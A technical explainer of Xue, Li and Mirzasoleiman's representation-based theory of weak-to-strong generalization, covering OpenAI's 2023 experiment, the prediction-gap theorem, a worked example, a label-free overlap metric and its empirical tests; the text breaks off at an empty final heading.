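# Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman's representation-based theory of weak-to-strong generalization

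## Weak supervision and the question the paper asks

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable AI model trained on a less capable model's imperfect labels can make fewer mistakes than the less capable model. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trace this result to the two models' representations, the vectors of internal values that each model computes for an input. They argue that the strong model copies only the errors that come from what the weak model's main representation directions miss and the strong model's main directions capture. One can compute the size of this overlap without true labels, and in their experiments on molecular and language models it tracked the strong model's error after training. The theory predicts how far the strong model falls short of its own best, rather than how much it improves on the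 weak model.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, all at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. Part of their funding came from a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation and a Superalignment grant from OpenAI, the company whose experiment the paper tries to explain.

### OpenAI's 2023 experiment

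Developers steer language models largely by human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they could not do for a million lines of intricate code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. They had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. This setup works with any pair of models and needs no human raters, and the experimenters can score the outcome because they know the true answers.

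The procedure consists of three training runs. The experimenters fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, which gives the weak model. The weak model then labels a fresh set of examples, and they fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included, to get the weak-to-strong model. Finally they fine-tune the same large model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling, a reference for what the large model can do under perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) locates the weak-to-strong model between the other two:

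PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

A PGR of 1 means the strong model did as well with weak labels as with true ones, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues ran this on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 language tasks, which they converted to two-way classification, strong models recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, where the model must find the best move, the PGR was near zero with the smallest weak models and above 40% when the two models were close in size. For a given weak model, it fell as the strong model grew. Results were worst for reward modelling, a core step in reinforcement learning from human feedback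 in which the model predicts which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred. Plain training on this task usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Simple changes helped in some settings. An extra loss term that rewards the strong model for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak label, raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model. On chess, it helped to train a series of increasingly large models, each supervised by the one before it. No method worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

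They also describe two ways their experiment differs from human supervision. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy their supervisors much more readily than the large models in the experiment, which had no special training in predicting small models. The pretraining data also contained human-level text on many of the test tasks, which may have made the right answers artificially easy to elicit. Both differences would make the results too optimistic. They offer one small test with image models as evidence against the second concern. AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a stronger model pretrained without class labels, and the stronger model's accuracy was still well above AlexNet's.

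Later work has recovered a much larger share of the gap in small tests, but has shown little improvement so far at production scale. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine of Anthropic's Claude agents, with unlimited access to the test score, had found methods that recovered 97% of the gap on chat preference data. Two researchers who spent a week tuning earlier methods had recovered 23%. When one of the agents' best methods was applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training, the score improved by half a point, which is within noise. Training a stronger model simply to imitate a weaker one can also make it worse. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that imitation lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 56.7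 to about 50. When they transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the weaker teacher, the score rose to 63.1.

### The puzzle

Nothing in the basic procedure asks the strong model to improve on its labels. Its training loss is lowest when it reproduces the weak model's outputs exactly, and Burns and colleagues noted that with unlimited data plain training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. (This assumes that the strong model is able to express whatever the weak model does, an assumption that becomes important below.)

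Burns and colleagues found that the strong model partly imitated its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor very often, in many cases more often than the supervisor was right, which can only happen if it repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, test accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point, which can be found only with true labels, raised PGR by around 5 percentage points there and 15 on the language tasks. Yet larger strong models agreed *less* with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suspected that generalization depends a lot on the structure of the errors and how easy they are to imitate. They varied the type of error in the weak labels in initial experiments, and the results suggested that plain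 training generalizes better when the errors are harder for the strong model to imitate.

Some earlier theories explain weak-to-strong generalization by assuming that training stops short of fitting the weak model's mistakes. Xue and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, because a large network can fit wrong training labels almost perfectly and still predict well on new data, a phenomenon known as benign overfitting. They ask which properties of the two models determine whether the strong model repeats one of the weak model's errors. An answer would also bear on whether the strong model's error can be estimated without labels, which Burns and colleagues had listed as an open question.

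### The formal model

In the theory, pretraining gives each model a representation function h, which turns an input x (such as a sentence or a molecule) into a vector. Fine-tuning keeps h fixed and learns only a function f on top of it, so the complete model computes f(h(x)). The function f is linear, meaning it multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results. The labels y are real numbers. Fine-tuning uses regularised least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between prediction and label, plus a penalty on large weights. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

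There are two separate random samples from the same population. The weak model trains on ñ examples with their true labels. The strong model trains on n̂ other examples, whose true labels, collected in a vector ŷ, the weak-to-strong model never sees. If h_w and h_s are the two representation functions, the three training runs look like this:

- The weak model f_w minimises the average of (f(h_w(x)) − y)² over its own ñ examples, plus the penalty with strength β_w.
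- The weak-to-strong model f_w2s minimises the average of (f(h_s(x)) − f_w(h_w(x)))² over the n̂ examples, plus the penalty with strength β_s. The weak model's output stands where the label should be.
- The strong ceiling f_sc minimises the average of (f(h_s(x)) − y)² over the same n̂ examples, with true labels and the same kind of penalty.

Each model's test error is its expected squared error on new data, written Err_w, Err_w2s and Err_sc. The gain, Err_w − Err_w2s, is the weak-to-strong model's improvement over its supervisor. With error as the performance measure, the PGR is the gain divided by Err_w − Err_sc.

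Xue and colleagues give three reasons for studying language models as linear functions on frozen vectors, even though real ones are not. First, practitioners often train only a linear layer on a large model's fixed outputs, as with embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for other programs to use. Second, they argue that fine-tuning a whole language model tends to stay in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model whose representation of an input is the gradient of its output with respect to the weights. Third, the linear theory's predictions held up in their own experiments when they fine-tuned entire language models.

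In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained on true labels and got an average accuracy of 72% with linear layers on frozen final-layer activations and 82% with full fine-tuning. When they first fine-tuned the model on *weak* labels and then fitted a linear layer with true ones, accuracy was 78%. So fine-tuning had changed the representation in a useful way, which cannot happen in a theory that holds h fixed. The tangent-kernel argument partly answers this objection, since its representation comes from gradients and not from the last layer, but it holds only to the extent that the weights stay close to their starting values.

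### The prediction gap

The main theorem concerns a fourth quantity, the prediction gap:

PredGap = the expected value of (f_w2s(h_s(x)) − f_sc(h_s(x)))² on new data

PredGap compares the weak-to-strong model with the strong ceiling and does not involve the weak model's test error. The two models share their inputs, their representation and, in the analysis, their penalty, so any difference between them comes from the labels. The solution to regularised least squares is linear in the labels, so subtracting the strong ceiling from the weak-to-strong model leaves exactly the function the strong model would have learned with only the weak model's errors as labels. PredGap is the average squared size of that function on new data. The puzzle about imitation therefore reduces to calculating how much of the weak model's errors the strong model learns, and the theorem expresses the answer in terms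 of the two representations.

What a user of the model cares about is Err_w2s, and Xue and colleagues connect it to PredGap in three ways.

If the strong ceiling's predictions nearly equal the true labels, then PredGap ≈ Err_w2s. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman consider this plausible because the model of ultimate interest is superhuman and might get everything right if it had true labels. The assumption fits the 2023 language tasks poorly, given the 82% above.

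With small regularisation and well-conditioned representations, Err_w2s ≈ PredGap + Err_sc. "Well-conditioned" means that the directions carrying the strong model's reliable information have variances of comparable size, none close to zero. Expanding the square in Err_w2s gives PredGap, Err_sc and a cross term. The cross term is twice the average product of the difference between the two strong models' predictions and the strong ceiling's error. When the penalty is small, the strong ceiling is close to the best linear fit, whose error is uncorrelated with any linear function of the representation. The difference between the two models is such a function, so the cross term vanishes as the samples grow.

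In general, only a bound holds: √Err_w2s ≤ √PredGap + √Err_sc, from the triangle inequality.

Some invented numbers show how much these differ. Let Err_sc be 0.05 and PredGap 0.10. The additive relation then puts Err_w2s at about 0.15, while the general bound allows anything up to 0.29. Suppose the additive relation holds and two weak models lead to this same PredGap. If one has a test error of 0.40, the gain is 0.25 and the PGR is 71%. If the other has a test error of 0.16, the gain is 0.01 and the PGR is 9%. With a weak model whose test error is 0.12 and the same PredGap, the gain would be negative, meaning the strong model would do worse than its supervisor.

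A small prediction gap is therefore a good sign about the strong model, but we also need Err_w to establish that weak-to-strong generalization took place. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) make the same distinction in a related linear setting. They prove that neither beating the supervisor nor matching a model trained on true labels implies the other.

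## Which of the weak model's errors the strong model copies

Xue and colleagues divide each model's representation into two groups of directions to calculate how much of the weak model's errors the strong model learns. The first group has the same statistics in the training sample as in the whole population, so whatever a model learns through it carries over to new data. Training examples have almost nothing in common along the remaining directions. A model can use these to memorise individual labels, but what it memorises barely affects its predictions on other examples. Both the weak model's test errors and the share of them that the strong model copies therefore depend on the first group of directions.

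### Principal and non-principal representations

The population covariance matrix of a representation, Σ = E[h(x)h(x)ᵀ], has eigenvectors that are directions in the space of representations. Each eigenvalue is the mean square of h(x) along its direction. Xue and colleagues select some of these eigenvectors. The part of h(x) that lies along them is the principal representation and the rest is the non-principal representation. They call a representation decomposable if some selection meets five conditions, with a probability that approaches 1 as the samples grow:

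- The covariances and the average squared labels stay bounded.
- On the principal part, the covariance in the sample is close to the covariance in the population. The same goes for the average product of representation and label. Both must hold in the weak model's training sample and in the strong model's.
- On the non-principal part, the kernel matrix (the table of inner products between all pairs of examples), divided by the sample size, is close to γ times the identity matrix. In other words, all examples have about the same length there and any two are nearly orthogonal.
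- The non-principal parts of examples from the two different samples are also nearly orthogonal, or else very small.
- In the population, the non-principal part has little variance in any single direction.

A second number, δ, sets how strict the third condition is. If δ is zero, the non-principal kernel matrix has to be almost exactly γ times the identity. If δ is much larger than γ, the matrix only has to be small. The second condition requires the error in the covariance to be of smaller order than γ² + δ² + ρ², where ρ is the smallest eigenvalue in the principal part. Including a direction with a small eigenvalue in the principal part may therefore require a very precise sample estimate.

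Two families of representations meet the definition. The first has a low intrinsic dimension, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ divided by the largest. If a representation has 10,000 entries and the eigenvalues of Σ are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, its intrinsic dimension is about 2. When the representations and labels are bounded and the sample is large enough, the whole representation is principal and γ is zero, even if the representation has more entries than there are training examples. Xue and colleagues consider this case relevant because low-rank structure is common in deep networks.

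The other family has k strong entries with variance 1 and a very large number of noise entries that share a total variance of σ². For a sample of n examples, γ = σ²/n and δ is zero. If n is 1,000, σ² is 100 and there are 10 million noise entries, each example's noise vector has a squared length of about 100, and the inner product of two such vectors is typically around 0.03. After division by n, the kernel matrix has 0.1 on its diagonal and about 0.00003 elsewhere, so each training example's noise vector is nearly orthogonal to the others. A linear function can use these directions to fit 1,000 arbitrary labels whose mean square is 1. On new data its average squared output is only about 0.0001, because a new example's noise vector is almost orthogonal to all the old ones.

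Xue and colleagues also prove that adding noise of this kind to an entirely principal representation leaves it decomposable, which allows more complicated cases. With this noise, however, the vector must have many more entries than n², so well over a million for 1,000 examples. The last-layer vectors of large language models usually have a few thousand. The gradient vectors in the tangent-kernel argument have one entry per weight, so they are long enough, but that doesn't guarantee that their entries behave like independent noise.

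### The matrices P_w and P_s

The two models' representations can have different lengths and unrelated coordinates, so their directions cannot be compared one by one. The theory compares label patterns instead. A label pattern is a list of n̂ numbers, one for each of the strong model's training examples. For each model, Xue and colleagues define a matrix that takes a label pattern and returns the part of it that the model can express through its principal representation:

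P = K(K + (β + γ)I)⁻¹

K is the kernel matrix of the principal representation on those n̂ examples, divided by n̂, and I is the identity matrix. β is the explicit penalty on large weights. γ comes from the non-principal part of the representation and acts as implicit regularisation, because the model can memorise part of a label through directions specific to that example, which leaves less for the principal directions to fit. P_w uses the weak model's K, β and γ, and P_s uses the strong model's.

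Each eigenvector of K is a label pattern, and P multiplies it by λ/(λ + β + γ), where λ is its eigenvalue. If β + γ is 0.1, P keeps 91% of a pattern with λ = 1, half of one with λ = 0.1 and 9% of one with λ = 0.01. It completely removes patterns that the principal representation cannot produce. P is a softened projection, because an exact projection would keep all or none of each pattern. I − P gives the part that the model misses.

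Limiting the size of a network can have the same effect as a penalty. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. In its formula for the weak network's error, each direction of the target is weighted by ν/(ψ + ν), where ψ is the direction's eigenvalue and ν depends on the network's width. I − P shrinks a pattern by the same factor, with β + γ in place of ν.

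### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.8, the paper's main result, assumes that both representations are decomposable and that each model's penalty β is at least as large as its δ. Then, with high probability,

PredGap = ‖P_s(I − P_w)ŷ/√n̂‖² ± o(1)

where ŷ is the list of true labels, the double bars denote the length of a vector, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as the samples grow. To evaluate the formula, start with the true labels, take out what the weak model can express, keep the part of the remainder that the strong model can express, and average the squares.

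The proof begins with the weak model's errors on the strong model's training examples, which the weak model did not train on (Lemma A.12). It then uses the five conditions to simplify the explicit solution of regularised least squares. It replaces the non-principal kernel matrix with γI and drops the inner products between the two samples' non-principal parts, which are close to zero. On the principal part, both samples have nearly the same statistics as the population, so the proof can replace the weak model's sample statistics with the strong model's. The result is (I − P_w)ŷ, the errors that the weak model would make if it had fitted the true labels of these n̂ examples through its principal representation alone. The mean square of these errors also approximates the weak model's test error, Err_w, as long as the labels' mean square in the sample is close to that in the population.

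The next step is to find how these errors affect the strong model (Lemma A.13). When the strong model is trained on any list of bounded labels e, its average squared output on new data is about ‖P_s e/√n̂‖². To show this, Xue and colleagues again replace the non-principal kernel matrix with γI, then split the output into principal and non-principal contributions. The non-principal contribution vanishes because those directions have so little variance in the population, as in the earlier example, where memorised labels left a trace of 0.0001. The prediction gap is the average squared output when the labels are the weak model's errors, so substituting (I − P_w)ŷ for e gives the theorem.

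A better weak model has a P_w that covers more of the labels, which tends to shrink the prediction gap. But the gap is also small when P_s is small. A strong model with no useful principal directions has P_s = 0 and a gap of zero, because it learns nothing from either weak or true labels.

### A worked example

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example simple enough to calculate by hand. The label y is a standard normal variable. The first entry of the strong model's representation is y itself. The first entry of the weak model's representation is √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ. Here ζ is standard normal noise independent of y, and η, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the signal. All other entries in both representations are high-dimensional noise. The penalties are much smaller than γ, which is close to zero.

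Let η be 0.6. The weak model's best prediction of y is √0.6 times its first entry, which is 0.6y + √0.24·ζ. Its error is the true label minus this prediction:

y − (0.6y + √0.24·ζ) = 0.4y − √0.24·ζ

Since y and ζ are uncorrelated, the mean squares of the two terms add, so the weak model's test error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

The strong model trains on the labels 0.6y + √0.24·ζ. Its only principal direction is y, so it learns to predict 0.6y from that direction. It has no principal direction for ζ, but it can memorise the values of ζ in the training set through its noise entries, so it fits the weak labels almost perfectly. On new data the memorised part disappears and the prediction is 0.6y. The strong model has copied the error 0.4y and dropped the error √0.24·ζ, which leaves a test error of 0.16. The strong ceiling predicts y almost exactly, so the prediction gap is also 0.16. The gain over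 the weak model is 0.24, or 60% of the distance to the strong ceiling.

The error that the strong model copies makes all its predictions too small by the same factor. How much this error matters depends on how the task is scored. If the task were only to predict the sign of y, the strong model would always be right, while the weak model would be wrong about 22% of the time.

For other values of η, the weak model's error is 1 − η and the strong model's is (1 − η)²:

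| η | Err_w | Err_w2s (equal to PredGap here) | Gain | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

As the weak model improves, the prediction gap keeps falling. The gain rises until η reaches 0.5 and then falls, because a good weak model leaves less to correct. Choosing the weak model with the smallest prediction gap would give the best strong model but, at the high end of the range, a small gain.

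In every row the strong model's error is the square of the weak model's. Oliveira and Paquette derive this square as a lower limit on the strong network's error in their own setting, for a target with a mean square of 1 and no matter when training stops. The same limit follows from Theorem 3.8 if the labels have a mean square of 1 and the strong ceiling is perfect. The vector u = ŷ/√n̂ then has length 1, so P_s(I − P_w)u is at least as long as its component along u. Because the strong ceiling is perfect, P_s leaves u unchanged, and this component is uᵀ(I − P_w)u. The eigenvalues of I − P_w lie between 0 and 1, so the component is at least ‖(I − P_w)u‖², which is Err_w. Squaring gives PredGap ≥ Err_w². Under these assumptions, a weak model with an error of 0.40 can never produce a strong model with an error below 0.16, however different their representations are, so each strong model in the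 example has the lowest error possible given its weak model's error.

### Benign overfitting

In the example, the strong model reproduces its supervisor's labels almost exactly in training and still makes fewer than half the squared errors on new data. Wu and Sahai had already analysed such benign overfitting for one particular data distribution. Xue and colleagues give a general version, Theorem 4.1, which adds three conditions to decomposability:

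- In the strong model, both δ and β are small compared with γ. It can then fit any list of bounded labels, because its training error is at most about (β/(β + γ))² times the labels' mean square. If β is 0.001 and γ is 0.1, that factor is about 0.0001.
- The strong ceiling is nearly perfect, so Err_sc is close to zero.
- The quantity ‖P_s(I − P_w)ŷ/√n̂‖² is smaller than Err_w by a fixed amount Δ.

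Under these conditions, the weak-to-strong model's training error is close to zero, and its test error is at most Err_w − Δ plus a vanishing term. In the worked example, Δ is 0.24.

The condition on Δ comes close to assuming that the strong model improves on the weak one. With a perfect strong ceiling, the strong model's test error equals the prediction gap, so requiring the gap to be below Err_w means requiring an improvement. The theorem adds that an almost perfect fit to the weak labels does not cancel this improvement. The strong model can imitate its supervisor on the training examples and still outperform it on new data, because only part of the imitation carries over.

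It also matters that the strong ceiling is nearly perfect, because its own errors can add to the prediction gap and use up the margin Δ. Xue and colleagues note that the theorem extends to imperfect ceilings but don't give the extension.

Overfitting is benign only for errors outside the patterns that the strong model's principal representation can express. In OpenAI's experiment, stopping training early improved the results, so some of the overfitting there did harm. The theory doesn't include training time, but early stopping regularises much as a larger β does, which suggests an explanation. Raising β + γ from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the share of a pattern that P_s keeps from 50% to 9% when λ = 0.01, but only from 99% to 91% when λ = 1. If the true labels consist mostly of patterns with large λ, and the weak model's errors mostly of patterns with small λ, stopping early removes much of the error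 but little of the true labels.

In the networks that Oliveira and Paquette study, the strong network outperforms the weak one only if its training stops early. If it trains to the end, it reproduces the weak network. Oliveira and Paquette assume unlimited training data, which leaves no private directions in which a network could harmlessly memorise errors.

### When there is no gain, and gains the theorem misses

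Theorem 3.8 does not guarantee that the strong model improves on its supervisor. Suppose the two models have the same representation, with a single principal entry that equals the label and has variance 1, and β + γ is 0.1 for both. The weak model shrinks the label by the factor 1/1.1 and predicts 0.91y. The strong model shrinks that prediction by the same factor, to 0.83y, while the strong ceiling predicts 0.91y. The prediction gap is only about 0.007, but the strong model's test error is 0.030, nearly four times the weak model's 0.008.

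Without regularisation, this shrinkage disappears and the formula gives all three models the same error. With finite samples, however, the strong model can still outperform the weak one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses such a case, in which the two models have the same features and the same unregularised training and differ only in their training data. Whether the strong model does better depends on the number of weak labels. This does not contradict Theorem 3.8, which is asymptotic and whose conditions make the errors from limited samples vanish. The theorem gives no explicit rate at which these errors vanish, so it cannot be used to work out how many examples are enough to safely ignore them.

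Sampling errors can also produce a gain when the representations differ but both are good enough for the task. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a weak model trained on a limited number of noisy labels. The noise distorts the weak model's predictions along all the directions it uses. The strong model copies the distortion along the directions both models share. Along the weak model's other directions, the distortion acts like random label noise, and the strong model averages most of it out. The variance along those directions is multiplied by d_s/N, where d_s is the number of directions the strong model uses and N is the number of weak labels. With 10 directions and 1,000 labels, only 1% of it remains. Theorem 3.8 would give a prediction gap near zero in this case and could not explain the gain, because with unlimited data neither model would have any distortion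 to correct.

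## The label-free metric and how well it tracked real models

The formula in Theorem 3.8 contains the true labels, which someone relying on weak supervision doesn't have. Xue and colleagues therefore consider the largest prediction gap that any labels of the same overall size could produce. This maximum depends only on how the two models represent the inputs, so one can compute it from unlabelled data.

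### Removing the labels

The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Let C be the mean square of the true labels, so that the vector ŷ/√n̂ in the theorem has length √C. The matrix P_s(I − P_w) can lengthen this vector by at most its operator norm, which gives Corollary 5.1:

PredGap ≤ C · ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖² + o(1)

C is fixed for a given dataset, so only ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the overlap metric, varies between pairs of models. It lies between 0 and 1 and is large if the strong model can express at least one label pattern that the weak model can't.

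Corollary 5.2 uses the fact that a good strong model can express most of the true labels. Split the labels into P_s ŷ, which the strong model can express, and (I − P_s)ŷ, which it can't. The second part is what the strong ceiling gets wrong, so its mean square is about Err_sc, provided that the labels' mean square in the sample is close to that in the population. Applying P_s(I − P_w) to both parts and adding the lengths gives:

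PredGap ≤ (√C · ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖ + √Err_sc)² + o(1)

Both bounds are easy to evaluate in the worked example with η = 0.6, where C is 1, the strong ceiling is nearly perfect, and each model has a single principal direction. Let u be the pattern of true labels and q the weak model's pattern, both scaled to length 1. Their inner product is √0.6. The strong model can express only u, and the part of u that the weak model misses is u − √0.6·q, which has length √0.4, or about 0.63. This length is the overlap metric, so Corollary 5.1 limits the prediction gap to 0.40. Corollary 5.2 uses only the component of the missed part along u, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Squaring that gives 0.16, the exact prediction gap.

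The 0.40 from Corollary 5.1 is also the weak model's own error, so this bound doesn't show whether the strong model improves on its supervisor. The corollary can never show a gain when the strong ceiling is perfect. In that case P_s leaves ŷ unchanged, so (I − P_w)P_s turns ŷ into the weak model's errors, whose mean square is Err_w. The matrix (I − P_w)P_s is the transpose of P_s(I − P_w) and has the same operator norm, so C · ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖² can't be smaller than Err_w. Xue and colleagues use the bound to rank weak models, and it may still do that correctly.

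Even for this purpose, the projections have to be soft. Suppose P_w and P_s were exact projections, with 50 principal directions for the weak model and 100 for the strong model. Because the strong model has more directions, it could express some label pattern orthogonal to all 50 of the weak model's patterns. P_s(I − P_w) would leave that pattern unchanged, so the metric would equal 1. The same would hold for any weak model with fewer than 100 principal directions, regardless of its quality.

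Soft projections give less weight to patterns with small eigenvalues. With β + γ = 0.1, if a strong model expresses pattern A with eigenvalue 1 and pattern B with eigenvalue 0.01, P_s keeps 91% of A and 9% of B. If a weak model covers A well and misses B, the metric is about 0.09. If it covers B and misses A, the metric is about 0.91. The metric thus relies on the assumption that the patterns most prominent in the strong model's representation are the ones that matter for the task. If the true labels consisted entirely of B, the metric would rank these two weak models in the wrong order.

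Because the metric doesn't use labels, it can also miss differences that the theorem captures. Suppose the label is y = a + b, where a and b are independent with variances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the strong model has one principal direction for each. If a weak model represents only a, both it and the strong model trained on its labels predict a, with an error of 0.40. A second weak model, with the noisy representation from the worked example, also has an error of 0.40, but the strong model trained on its labels has an error of 0.16. With very little regularisation, the overlap metric is 1 for both weak models, since each has one principal direction and the strong model has two. Theorem 3.8 gives the correct prediction gap in both cases.

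### Computing the metric for real models

P_w and P_s can't be computed directly for a real model, because the principal directions depend on the whole population, which nobody observes, and a model has no fixed representation if fine-tuning changes all its weights. Xue and colleagues therefore approximate each P as K(K + β_eff I)⁻¹, where K is again a kernel matrix divided by the number of examples, and this approximation requires three choices.

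When fine-tuning trains only a linear layer, the representation is that layer's input vector, with a constant 1 appended because the layer in the experiments also learns an intercept. When fine-tuning changes all the weights, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman take the pretrained model's activations at every layer, normalise them layer by layer and join them into one long vector. Last-layer vectors gave worse results in this setting. They describe using activations as a simple heuristic that serves as a proof of concept. Their argument for applying the linear theory to full fine-tuning uses gradients as the representation instead.

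Principal directions tend to have large variance, so Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman keep the directions whose variance in the sample is at least α times the largest variance, where α is the cut-off. Finding these directions for the long activation vectors would take a lot of computation, so for those vectors they apply the same kind of rule to individual coordinates.

The effective regularisation, **β_eff**, is a single adjustable number that represents all the regularisation in real training, including forms that the theorem's β + γ doesn't cover, such as early stopping.

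After making these choices, one runs both pretrained models on the same unlabelled inputs, builds the two matrices and calculates the operator norm of P_s(I − P_w), which is its largest singular value. This requires no fine-tuning, so someone could compare several candidate supervisors before training anything. Xue and colleagues also suggest computing the metric from directions that represent a specific concept, such as honesty, to predict weak-to-strong generalization within one topic, but they haven't tried this.

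### Three experiments

In each experiment, Xue and colleagues kept the strong model fixed and varied the weak model. For each weak model, they ran the full weak-to-strong procedure, measured Err_w2s and compared it with the overlap metric.

| | Molecules | Text embeddings | Whole language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
| Weak models | 150 small transformers | 22 embedding models | 28 smaller language models |
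| Datasets | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | Justice, Commonsense | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, Cosmos QA |
| Fine-tuning | Linear layer | Linear layer | All weights |
| Err_w2s | Mean squared error | Share of wrong answers | Share of wrong answers |
| α (weak; strong) | 0.1; 0.1 | 0.001; 0.05 | 0.02 or 0.05, same for both |
| β_eff (weak; strong) | 0.1; 0.1 | 0.0001; 0.01 | 0.2 to 8 for each |

The molecular experiment is closest to the theory, because it uses a linear function on frozen vectors to predict a number, a physical property of a molecule. MolBERT is a language-model architecture that its developers pretrained on molecules for 100 passes through the GuacaMol dataset. Xue and colleagues pretrained the weak models on the same dataset. These models all have two layers and differ only in the length of their internal vectors (64, 128 or 256 entries) and the number of pretraining passes (1 to 50).

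The embedding experiment uses two datasets from ETHICS, a benchmark in which models make yes-or-no judgements about basic moral concepts. NV-Embed-v2 was at the top of a leaderboard for embedding models at the time. The weak models were much more varied than those in the molecular experiment, ranging from an old method that averages fixed word vectors to recent transformer models, including one specialised in medical text.

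In the experiment with whole language models, Xue and colleagues ran Burns and colleagues' released code on science exam questions (SciQ), product reviews (Amazon Polarity) and commonsense reading comprehension (Cosmos QA). The weak models had between about 60 million and 774 million parameters, and the strong model had 7 billion. Training took one pass through the data.

Xue and colleagues report a strong correlation between the overlap metric and Err_w2s on all eight datasets, with smaller overlap tending to go with lower error in the weak-to-strong model. They measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the models in exactly the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The experiments therefore test whether the metric ranks weak models correctly, not whether the bounds are close to the true prediction gap. Err_sc is constant within each experiment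 because the strong model and the data stay the same, so wherever Err_w2s ≈ PredGap + Err_sc holds, ranking the models by error also ranks them by prediction gap.

The correlation on the five language datasets goes beyond what the theory covers. The theory deals only with squared error, but these experiments trained models with cross-entropy, a classification loss, and measured the share of wrong answers. The Qwen-7B experiment also let the representations change, while the theory assumes they are fixed.

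The metric from Corollary 5.2, ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖, performed about as well as the simpler overlap metric, although its bound is much tighter in the worked example. For exact projections, it is the square of the overlap metric (0.4 and 0.63 in the example), so both give the same ranking. With soft projections the relation is only approximate, but the tighter bound still adds little if one only wants a ranking.

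### Comparison with model size

In the molecular experiment, the metric captured differences in how well weak models supervised that their size did not. Some weak models with vectors of length 64 led to a lower Err_w2s than some with vectors of length 128. Xue and colleagues think the smaller models had probably learned better representations through longer pretraining.

They made a similar comparison in the Qwen-7B experiment, using only weak models whose activation vectors had at most 8,000 entries (10,000 for SciQ). Among these models, the length of the vector and the number of coordinates left after the cut-off α both correlated poorly with Err_w2s. The overlap metric still correlated strongly, which suggests that it matters which patterns a weak model can express and not just how many. Because the comparison leaves out the models with the longest vectors, we can't tell from it whether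 the metric also outperforms size over the whole range.

### Tuning the metric with labels

Computing the metric requires no labels, but choosing α and β_eff may require them. Xue and colleagues used one setting for all three datasets in the molecular experiment and one for both datasets in the embedding experiment. In the Qwen-7B experiment, they tried two values of α and seven values of β_eff for each of the two matrices, or 98 combinations, and reported the best result for each dataset. Identifying the best combination requires the measured Err_w2s of the weak-to-strong models, and measuring that requires true labels. Picking the best of 98 also makes the reported correlation higher than it would be with a setting chosen in advance.

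The effect of this selection seems limited. Even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6 on all three datasets, and selection can't have inflated that figure. If the 28 models were unrelated, a correlation this high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. Seven of them belong to one family, LaMini, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but a correlation of zero is still very unlikely. In the embedding experiment, some settings lowered the correlation more, though it stayed clearly positive in most cases.

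Xue and colleagues also tested whether settings chosen on some models carry over to others. They randomly split the 22 embedding models in half, chose α and β_eff on one half and calculated the correlation on the other, and repeated this 20 times. The average correlation was 0.885 on Justice (standard deviation 0.16) and 0.67 on Commonsense (standard deviation 0.20). These are the fairest figures for someone who wants to use the metric, because the models scored played no part in choosing the settings. The correlations varied a lot between splits, as one would expect with only 11 models in each half.

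Xue and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a small labelled set would be enough for tuning. But tuning also requires training and testing several weak-to-strong models, and if nobody can label the task at all, the settings have to be chosen some other way. The settings differ widely between experiments. The weak models' β_eff was 0.0001 for text embeddings and at least 0.2 for whole language models, probably in part because the two kinds of representation have different scales.

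### What the correlations leave open

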